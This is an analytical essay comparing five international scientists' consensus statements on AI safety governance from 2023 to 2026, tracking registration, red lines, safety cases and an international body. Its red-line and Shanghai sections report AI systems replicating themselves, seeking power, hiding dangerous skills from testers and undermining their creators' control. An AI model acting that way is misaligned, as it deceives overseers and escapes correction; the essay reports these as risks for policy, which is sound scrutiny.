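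The group's demands changed little in July 2025. The April 2026 statement leaves out most of what the group asked for in 2023 and 2024, although the scientists still wanted legal limits on developers.

### Who signed

According to IDAIS, 19 people signed the first statement, 24 the second, 31 the third and 32 the fourth. Only six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, Hadfield, and Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, whose organisations helped to run the meetings. Zhang, one of the four founders, attended the Venice meeting but isn't on its list of signatories. Tsinghua University reports that all four founders signed in London.

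Some pairs of meetings share more signatories. Half of the people who signed in Beijing in March 2024 signed again in Shanghai in July 2025, and so did 18 of the 31 who had signed in Venice. Five of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee (Bengio, Russell, Xue, Zhang and Tegmark) signed in Shanghai, eleven weeks after the Singapore Consensus came out.

Some signatories worked in industry. ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, signed the Beijing statement, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. This weakens the argument that the Singapore meeting had to avoid governance demands because company employees were present. But employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed in Singapore, and nobody from those four companies signed any of the first four statements.

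### Registration, red lines and market access

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU. The statement came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) has the full text in English and Chinese. In it, the scientists recommend mandatory registration for creating, selling or using any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. This is broader than the registration in the *Science* paper, and would apparently apply even to a hospital that downloaded a powerful open model and adapted it to read scans.

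The Ditchley scientists also wanted independent audits, monitoring of large data centres, and red lines. If a system crossed a red line, the rules would require the immediate termination of the system and every copy of it. Developers of the most advanced models would have to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems would not cross these lines.

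That phrase comes close to licensing, and the Chinese version goes further by requiring developers to prove this to regulators *in order to obtain their approval*. The translator may have added the stronger wording, so it would be unwise to rely on it. The two versions of the 2026 London statement also differ, with millions of lives at stake in English and tens of millions in Chinese. But Russell said in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release that developers who can't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems," which supports the strict reading.

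At Ditchley the scientists hadn't said what the red lines should be. In Beijing five months later they listed five:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
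- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The line on power seeking covers what a system does, while the line on cyberattacks covers what it is able to do. A line on ability is stricter, because a model with the skill crosses it even if nobody ever uses that skill. The line on deception supports the other four, since tests for weapons skills, for example, are of little use on a model that can reliably hide those skills.

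To enforce the lines, the Beijing scientists wrote that "we should immediately implement domestic registration" for models and training runs above certain thresholds, where "we" presumably means governments. Registration was meant to help governments stop dangerous models from spreading or operating. The scientists also wanted multilateral institutions, and proposed that a country's access to world markets depend on whether an international audit found that its regulations met global standards.

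Limits on market access address the problem of a rival abroad who keeps training. If a developer moves to a country with no rules on AI, that country fails the audit and the developer can no longer sell its model elsewhere. This is a serious penalty for a company in a small country, but a much weaker one for a company in the United States or China, where the home market is huge and most frontier developers work.

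In both of these first two statements, the scientists also asked developers and government funders to devote at least a third of their AI research spending to safety. The *Science* paper makes the same request.

### The Venice carve-out

The third statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice in September 2024, most resembles a plan for the Singapore meeting. The scientists say that nobody has yet developed the science needed to control very advanced AI, and that researchers must begin developing it soon. To make this research possible, they want states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area" for scholars and engineers, separate from the wider contest over AI capabilities.

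States would only have to let their scientists work together while competing over everything else. They wouldn't have to require or forbid anything, so this isn't a governance demand. Seven months later, Chinese and Western scientists were drawing up research priorities together in Singapore. One of the Venice signatories, Ong Chen Hui, was an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which organised the Singapore meeting, though that doesn't prove that one meeting led to the other.

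She had also endorsed many governance proposals. Just before the carve-out, the Venice scientists said that states should eventually develop an international regime "to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks". They wanted an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including registration, disclosure and *tripwires* (warning signs agreed on in advance). The scientists asked for this regime and the carve-out in the same text, so a scientist who acted on the carve-out in Singapore need not have abandoned the rest of the statement.

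Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the Venice consensus as the group's most substantive, and it does propose more mechanisms than the earlier two. A model below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, which the scientists define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. After release, automatic checks would confirm that the safety case's assumptions still held and shut the model down if somebody used it in an environment the case didn't cover.

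But several of the verbs are weaker than in the Beijing statement. The international community "should consider" setting up the agreements under which states would register models. States "should mandate" regular testing, but they only "could require" that independent experts approve a safety case before a developer continues training or deployment. Market access was a firm condition in March, but here it is only an example of a penalty that states might use. The recommended share of research spending changed from at least a third to "a significant fraction".

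IDAIS dates the statement 8 September 2024, three weeks before the California veto. The clearest softening of verbs in the series therefore came before the setbacks that are supposed to explain the retreat. The scientists may have become more realistic since March, or a longer text with more mechanisms may just contain more options. Thirty-one people also had to agree on it, seven more than in Beijing.

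### Shanghai, three months after Singapore

Scientists were still making governance demands at the Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025, three months after the Singapore meeting. The Shanghai meeting was about deception by AI systems and the danger that people might lose control of them. IDAIS summarises the resulting statement as three recommendations. The first is to require "safety assurance" from developers by mandating safety evaluations, attempts by testers to make the model misbehave, and monitoring before and after deployment. The second is to establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The third is to do research on systems that are safe by design.

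Only the last of these is a research priority. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) likewise found that much of the content echoed the group's earlier statements. Concordia AI thought the main change was in how the scientists described the danger. They had earlier placed it largely in the future, but now wrote that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI isn't independent, because its chief executive signed the statement, but he had no obvious reason to play down its novelty.

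Summaries of the scientists' statements can be firmer than the originals. In Venice the scientists wrote that the international community "should consider" a framework of safety cases, but IT-Online's *Scientists call for global AI action to avert catastrophe* (2024) states that national authorities "should require" them. The word "mandating" in the Shanghai summary may also be firmer than the original, since Concordia AI's version of the same recommendation has only "safety assurance from frontier AI developers". The red lines and the call for safety assurance are in both accounts, so they are the safest evidence of continuity.

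The location also matters, because the meeting ended the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, China's premier used the conference to call for more global consensus on AI and propose a new international organisation for AI cooperation. Few places would have been more receptive to a request for an international body. Someone who believes the scientists retreated from governance demands could therefore argue that they still made demands where their hosts liked them and kept quiet elsewhere. That would be hard to distinguish from ordinary tact, and it would be a much smaller retreat than giving up on regulation.

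### London and the threat of the coming year

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which Zhang's institute posted on 27 May, has the full declaration in both languages. The declaration is about criminals, terrorists and lone individuals using AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The scientists expected people with minimal resources to gain some cyberattack capabilities within a year that previously only states had, and thought some damage was already likely.

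They list six priorities for cyberattacks and six for biology. Some concern defence, such as strengthening the computer systems of hospitals and power grids and replacing old software, while others would restrict developers. The scientists propose that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for cyber capability. A model that crossed one would have to be tested, and its wider release would be delayed. They want this arrangement "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

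The scientists explained that the delay need not be permanent. It would give the people who maintain important software time to repair it. For example, if a company found that its new model could break into a common web browser, under the London proposals it would first give the model to trusted defenders, who would repair the browser before the public got the model. For models with the most advanced skills, the company would also check customers' identities. This wouldn't work for open-weight models after their release, because nobody can recall them, so the scientists thought delay was especially important for those.

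On biology, they wanted tiers of oversight, like the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, with authorities getting early access to test the most worrying systems, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". They also wanted governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA as "an immediate priority". They had not asked for this screening in earlier statements, and their tone was as urgent as in their Beijing call for immediate registration.

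### The statements compared

The table covers six governance demands and, in the last row, research funding. If scientists had turned from rules to research, their calls for research funding should have become stronger as their governance demands weakened. "Demanded" means the scientists wrote that somebody should or must do the thing. "Suggested" means they used a weaker verb, such as "could" or "consider", or asked for a weaker version of the thing. The Shanghai column is based on summaries by IDAIS and Concordia AI, which are shorter than the statement, so a demand missing from them may still be in the statement.

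| | Ditchley, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Demanded: "mandatory registration" | Demanded: "should immediately implement" | Suggested (judgement): "should consider" agreements that include it | Not in the summaries | Absent |
| Safety case | Demanded in substance (judgement): developers "should demonstrate" | Demanded in substance (judgement): "onus should be on developers" | Demanded: "should submit a high-confidence safety case" | Demanded in substance (judgement): "safety assurance" | Absent |
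| Licensing or prior approval | Demanded (judgement): "to regulators' satisfaction" | Absent (judgement): only "levers" against dangerous models | Suggested: "could require" experts' approval | Not in the summaries | Suggested (judgement): "delayed release" |
| Red lines | Demanded: "defining clear red lines" | Demanded: "No AI system should" | Demanded: developers "must demonstrate" that systems will not cross them | Demanded: "Global Verifiable Red Lines" | Absent (judgement): thresholds only trigger tests and delay |
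| International body | Suggested (judgement): "international coordination process" | Demanded: "establish multilateral institutions" | Demanded: "we need an international body" | Demanded: "an international body" | Absent |
| Enforcement | Demanded: "mandate immediate termination" | Demanded: "enforcement mechanisms" | Demanded: "States should mandate" testing | Demanded: "mandating rigorous safety evaluations" | Demanded (judgement): "a legal compact" |
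| Research funding | Demanded: "one third" | Demanded: "at least one third" | Demanded: "a significant fraction" | Demanded: "investment" | Demanded: "should fund sustained safety research" |

On this coding, the scientists demanded five of the six governance measures at Ditchley, five in Beijing, four in Venice, at least four in Shanghai and one in London. Another reader could reasonably change some of these counts by one. For example, the Venice scientists wrote that the new body "would ensure" that states register models, and a reader who gives that phrase more weight than "should consider" would count five for Venice.

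The enforcement row depends more than any other on how its term is defined. It is the same throughout because it counts any legal duty on developers as enforcement. If it counted only penalties for breaking a rule, it would show a demand at Ditchley and in Beijing, a suggestion in Venice, and nothing specified in London.

The research row doesn't show a shift from rules to research. The scientists asked for research funding in every statement, and the request became vaguer over time. Their most precise figure, a third, appears in the two statements with the firmest governance demands. In 2024 the carve-out added a new point about research, which concerned who should cooperate rather than how much anyone should spend.

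The large drop came between Shanghai and London, a year after the Singapore meeting. Part of it comes from how the table was made. Its rows are the demands of 2023 and 2024, so a statement on a new subject will match few of them. If the rows had been DNA screening, customer identity checks and early access for defenders, London would have scored highest and the earlier statements would have matched almost nothing. Each meeting also had its own theme, and a treaty organisation that might take five years to set up would be little help against attacks expected within a year, the subject of the London declaration.

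With only five statements and a changing group of signatories, we can't tell whether the differences come from the theme or from a change of mind. The letter that Bengio and Hinton signed in October 2026 helps a little. Its signatories wanted an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems with advanced cyber skills, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. So Bengio, at least, had not lost interest in such a body when he signed the London declaration, which didn't call for one.

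### What became of the red lines

The change of theme doesn't fully explain the missing red lines, because two of the five Beijing lines covered the same dangers that the scientists discussed in London.

The imaginary successor to Kestrel can break into well-defended networks unaided. Under the Beijing statement, such a system should not exist if its attacks could do serious financial damage. Under the Ditchley statement, regulators would have to ensure that every copy was shut down. The scientists in Venice would have required a safety case showing that the model did not cross the Beijing lines, which the developer could hardly have made. Under the London declaration, the company would test the model, delay its wider release, let defenders use it first, and then sell it to customers whose identity it had checked.

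By 2026 the example was less hypothetical. The London scientists wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that some could carry out offensive operations that had once taken specialists weeks. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift" to people writing laboratory protocols. In Beijing, the group had said that no system should *substantially increase* someone's ability to design a weapon of mass destruction.

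By the group's own account, existing systems had come close to two of its red lines and may have crossed them. They may not have, because writing a protocol is only part of making a weapon, and a person may still have directed the cyber operations. But in London the scientists didn't say whether the red lines still applied, and they didn't ask anyone to shut a system down. These omissions are the best evidence in the series that they had lowered a demand.

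The scientists may have had practical reasons. Governments had not adopted the red lines, companies had already sold access to the systems, and some of the dangerous skills could soon be in open-weight models that no one could control. A scientist who expected serious attacks within a year may have preferred measures that could take effect in time. Discouragement about politics could also have led them to write much the same text. The declaration does not show which explanation is right, though people who had given up on binding rules from governments would probably not have asked for a legal compact.

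The sharpest contrast with the Singapore format is over synthetic DNA screening. In April 2026, all four founders of the Dialogues signed a declaration that screening should be mandatory. In July, the same four were on the committee responsible for the revised Singapore Consensus, whose note for policymakers calls for worldwide screening but does not ask governments to require it.
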